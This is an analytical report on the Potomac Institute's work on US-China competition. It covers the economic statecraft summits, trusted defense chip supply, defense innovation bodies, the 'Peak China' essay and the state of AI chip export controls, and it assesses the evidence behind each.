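In 2021 the Institute began the Global Competition Project, which it calls its flagship program. The project deals mainly with competition with China, in which AI is one of many technologies. Tim Welter, a former Air Force officer and congressional aide, conceived and leads it. The Institute's *Global Competition Project (GCP)* page explains how this rivalry differs from the Cold War. The United States never depended on the Soviet economy, but the American and Chinese economies depend on each other. China's rulers can also direct companies, universities and the army toward a single goal. The Institute therefore wanted American business and the public, as well as the military, to take part in the competition.

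The project began mainly with panels. In early 2022 Welter led discussions on energy, space, and whether the Defense Department thinks enough about economic ties when it prepares for war. Later the project held roundtables on industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, and on AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AUKUS roundtable, in May 2024, covered the part of the agreement under which the three share advanced technology. In its summary, the institute called for changes to antiquated government practices that discourage and delay commercial contracts.

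### The economic statecraft summits

The project's main subject is now economic statecraft, the use of trade, investment, finance and export controls to pursue national aims. *2025 Economic Statecraft Summit* (Welter, Blessing and colleagues, 2025) explained how it works. Companies, not governments, do most of the world's buying, selling and building, and some of their choices affect national security. A government that wants companies to choose differently has to change which choices are profitable. For example, a chip company may want to sell its best AI processors in China until an export rule makes the sale illegal.

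The Institute holds a yearly summit on economic statecraft with Texas A&M University's Bush School of Government and Public Service. At the July 2024 meeting, speakers complained that no agency was in charge. The Institute's *2024 Economic Statecraft Summit Report* (2024) called for a national strategy and doctrine, dedicated funding, changes in how Congress and the agencies organize the work, and closer cooperation with allies.

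The Institute has said that this report informed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets military policy and authorizes spending. The timing makes much influence unlikely. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the Senate's version on June 13, 2024, six weeks before the summit met, according to the committee's *National Defense Authorization Act Executive Summary* (2024). The Potomac Institute published its report on October 10, and the president signed the act on December 23. The report could still have reached the people negotiating the final text that autumn. But the act made narrower supply-chain changes than observers had expected, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a law firm's guide for contractors. The report's largest requests also went unmet. A year later, Welter and colleagues wrote that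 the government still had no published strategy or doctrine for economic statecraft, and that many of the offices doing the work had no dedicated funding for it. If the report influenced the law, it probably did so in smaller provisions.

The next summit took place in October 2025, during a government shutdown. Welter and colleagues reported that speakers widely agreed that the United States is in "an economic war" with China. The most important of their eleven recommendations was a cabinet-level body to coordinate trade, investment and industrial policy. They also wanted Congress to give one committee, or a group of committee leaders, a clear path for handling economic statecraft bills, because the House committee on competition with China can investigate but cannot write laws. New economic laws would carry expiry dates and reporting requirements, so Congress would have to check whether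 they worked. Agencies would pool their economic data, and companies would have one office to report harm from tariffs or export rules to.

Welter and colleagues wrote that the Defense Department had become the "agency of choice" for economic statecraft largely because it had the resources, and that summit participants doubted it had the right staff, expertise and legal powers. The government has since enlarged the department's role. The Economic Defense Unit that the Senate was then proposing inside the department now exists, according to *Economic Warfare and Military Power*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

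The recommendations came from discussion among invited speakers, whose organizations included the chip designer Marvell, the chip-equipment maker ASML, and the investment firms Carlyle and Andreessen Horowitz. Such companies can gain or lose a lot from subsidies and export controls. Because the organizers banned attributing remarks to individuals, readers cannot tell whose interests a given recommendation might serve. Welter and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody has good measures of whether economic statecraft succeeds.

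The tone also changed between the two meetings. In 2024 the Institute put free-market principles and national values first among the summit's themes. Welter and colleagues noted that speakers in 2025 hardly discussed how to balance security against free markets. By then the government had taken stakes in Intel and in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and had made a revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Welter and colleagues warned that picking winners could lead to corruption, market bubbles and policies that change with each administration. They wanted a clear test of which economic problems count as security problems, but did not propose one.

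The two hosts scheduled the sixth summit, on how private companies could serve the national interest, for October 5–6, 2026. The Bush School advertised it as "a do-tank event, not a think-tank event" and promised published recommendations. Days earlier, the Institute had published *War By Other Ledgers*, a book of essays on economic statecraft that Welter edited with Jennifer Buss and Kimberly Sloan.

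### Secure chips for weapons

The Institute's work on computer chips began before the summits with a narrower problem, the military's difficulty in buying chips it can trust. Ted Glum, the Institute director who once ran the Defense Microelectronics Activity, described the problem in STEPS in 2024. The military's share of the chip market is commonly estimated at about 1%, far too little to influence what manufacturers design. Manufacturers often delay the military's orders or never fill them because the orders are small. Weapons also stay in service much longer than chips stay in production, and redesigning and retesting a weapon whenever a part is discontinued would cost too much.

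Glum meant three things by trust. The military must be able to get a chip when it needs one. The chip must do its job and nothing else, with no hidden off switch or back door. And the chip must not reveal to an enemy how the weapon works.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States, mainly helps with supply. An American factory can still turn down a small order, and someone can still tamper with a design there. A chip also passes through separate companies for design, packaging and testing. Some of these companies are five to twenty tiers below the main contractor, which may be unable to trace them all.

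As a remedy, Glum proposed expanding the Trusted Foundry Program, through which the Defense Department inspects and approves companies at every stage of production. The program had 81 approved suppliers when he wrote. It also combines small orders from several projects on one silicon wafer so that a factory can make them in a single run.

The program cannot supply the newest chips. The government once had its own factory, but keeping it up to date cost too much, so from 2004 it paid IBM for access to an advanced one. IBM later handed its factories to GlobalFoundries, which decided in 2018 to stop at the 12-nanometer generation. Newer generations have smaller numbers. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of these newer chips, including the leading AI processors. The program could not approve those factories because it was limited to companies owned and operating in the United States,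 the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

Glum wanted factories to earn approval if they take CHIPS Act subsidies, and the program to cover more allied countries, with several levels of trust. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to buy approved chips, which would enlarge the market for them. The military would also stockpile enough parts to cover its long-term needs. Stockpiling makes sense for an old radar part about to go out of production, but it would work less well for AI processors, because newer ones soon overtake them.

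Glum was defending a program that his own agency had managed. His main evidence was that no known malicious part had come from an approved supplier in more than 15 years. But a well-hidden back door would go undetected, and he gave no comparable figure for ordinary suppliers. He also did not estimate what his purchasing rule would cost a power company. He was right, though, that a factory's location does not settle whether its chips are safe.

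### Buying from young companies

In 2024 the Institute compared four organizations that try to help the military build systems faster by working with young technology companies. The Defense Innovation Unit pays commercial companies for prototypes. AFWERX looks for new technology for the Air Force, and SOFWERX does so for special operations forces. In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit that invests in companies on behalf of the intelligence agencies. Their methods differ too much for a count of deals to rank them fairly.

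John Wilson, a senior fellow who contributed to an Institute report on defense innovation, argued in STEPS that such bodies should learn from venture capital by moving quickly, dropping failing projects early, and shifting the people and money elsewhere without harming anyone's career. His example was an electric vehicle program that Congress funded through DARPA in 1993. Regional groups of companies, universities and laboratories received quarterly payments when they met agreed milestones. When a project failed, managers closed it and moved the unspent money to the next one on the list. Wilson knew the method well but was not a neutral judge of it, because he had founded one of those groups and run it for eight years.

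Wilson's figures for the Defense Innovation Unit came from the unit itself. It had made 359 prototype awards, and by the end of fiscal 2022 it counted 52, about one in seven, that had led to follow-on contracts with military customers. The final rate may be higher, since some prototypes were probably still under way. Sixteen of the 52 had become "programs of record", with an established place in the military's plans and budget. These figures do not show what the military would have bought without the unit, or whether the new equipment worked better than the old. Wilson warned against merely counting contracts and wanted to measure the resulting capabilities, but he offered no such measure.

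### "Peak China"

In its proposals for summits, chips and startups, the Institute mostly assumes that China is a strong and lasting rival. Patrick Ennis, a venture capitalist and senior fellow, questioned that assumption in his essay "Peak China", which the Institute published in September 2023 and reprinted in STEPS in 2024. He argued that China was at its height and would be "far weaker" by 2030, and that the United States would win if it could avoid a major confrontation until then. He thought the years in between would be dangerous, because a government that sees its chances of winning a war shrinking may act more aggressively.

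Ennis gave several reasons for expecting China to decline. Its population is aging before most of its people have become rich, and few immigrants come to offset this. Ambitious young people want to leave, and wealthy families move money abroad. Local officials ignore Beijing, and some, he wrote, switch on the pollution filters at coal plants only when inspectors visit. More than twenty years earlier, Chinese chipmakers had told him that billions in state money would soon make them world-class. In 2023 he still considered them far behind the leaders in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

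Ennis relied on personal experience and had made more than 50 trips to China. He deliberately left out data to stress things that are hard to measure, though he listed some further reading. Such experience can reveal what official statistics hide, but it can also mislead. Leaking roofs at two luxury hotels in Beijing are better evidence about the hotels' builders than about the country, and a foreign investor is likely to meet many people who have left China or want to. Ennis also got at least one figure wrong. He put the Han Chinese at about 70% of the population "according to official records", but the figure in China's 2020 census was about 91%. His forecast gives a date but no way to measure weakness, so a China with fewer workers and better missiles could count for or against it.

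Ennis's main policy proposal was that the United States should admit more Chinese immigrants, especially talented young ones, and let foreign students stay after they graduate. This proposal does not depend on the forecast, because talented immigrants benefit the United States whether China is rising or declining.

*Sun Tzu in the Supply Chain*, a 2026 article by Welter and McWeeney, describes how China gained ground in technology, with drones as the main example. It opened a series that the Institute produced with War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign affairs. In their account, the United States and its allies led the drone field in the early 2000s. Chinese companies learned from Western universities and copied Western products, then used state support to grow fast and sell cheaply. By the late 2010s one Chinese company, DJI, had more than 70% of the world's commercial drone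 market. China also gained a hold on the batteries, magnets and sensors that military drones need.

Welter and McWeeney write that the United States loses $225 billion to $600 billion a year to stolen secrets, piracy and counterfeits, and they blame China's government for most of it. The range matches an estimate that a private commission published in 2017, and it is too wide to guide policy.

The sharpest disagreement is over why Chinese companies succeed. Ennis thought that Huawei, Tencent and others had flourished because the government left them alone, while Welter and McWeeney credited a deliberate state strategy. They also thought that technology leaks out through Chinese researchers at Western universities, whereas Ennis wanted to attract more of these researchers. Both views can be right, since the United States gains from researchers who stay and may lose from some who go home. Welter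 and McWeeney have the better case on drones, because Ennis's theory does not explain how state support helped the Chinese drone industry take over the world market.

### The American lead in AI

Hollan and Hummel believed the United States led in AI, but they warned that another country might build their anomaly-detection system first. Their warning is compatible with "Peak China", which ran in the same issue of STEPS, because a country can weaken overall and still excel at particular technologies. The Soviet Union, for example, built first-rate submarines in the 1980s while its economy stagnated. If Ennis was right that a weakening China is more dangerous, the warning is even more important. The two essays differ more over timing. Ennis thought time favored the United States, while Hollan and Hummel feared that it could lose its lead if it delayed.

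On AI models, the evidence from 2026 favors Hollan and Hummel. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these models trail the strongest American ones by only some months. That is hard to reconcile with a general decline in Chinese technology, but it does not address Ennis's points about aging and debt.

Ennis's argument is stronger on chips. Chinese developers still want Nvidia's processors and have used them in data centers abroad instead of importing them. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited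 unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as before, if it lost all access to chips in data centers abroad.

Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the Chinese models' test scores overstate what their developers can achieve on their own.

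Test scores are also a poor measure of military power. An army has to build a model into its intelligence systems and weapons, and a model several months behind the best may be good enough for many of those uses. China's ability to make cheap drones in large numbers could then matter more than the remaining gap between models.

### The Institute's own position

Like STEPS, the 2025 summit report carries a disclaimer, so the views in it belong to its authors. The Potomac Institute has taken a position in its own name on economic power in general. Its *War By Other Ledgers* page presents the series as showing how the United States "can and should" use that power to compete, coerce and deter.

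The Potomac Institute has come closest to taking a position on AI in its publicity for four webinars scheduled from January to April 2026. Its *Events* page describes a "new global arms race" for computing power and electricity, and calls for the United States to quickly expand and secure its data centers, chip supply and power. It does not specify how much this should cost or who should pay.

The Institute has been more cautious about export controls on AI chips. Welter and colleagues listed them as one example of how economic and security policy are merging. The Institute's *Report Launch* page for their report grouped export controls with tariffs and industrial policy as "increasingly core foreign policy tools". Neither text argues for or against them. Glum said export rules sometimes do net harm by preventing defense companies from telling suppliers exactly what they need, and he cited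 a 2016 Institute study of the rules on arms exports. But his criticism concerned the Defense Department's own purchases, not whether American companies should sell AI chips to China.
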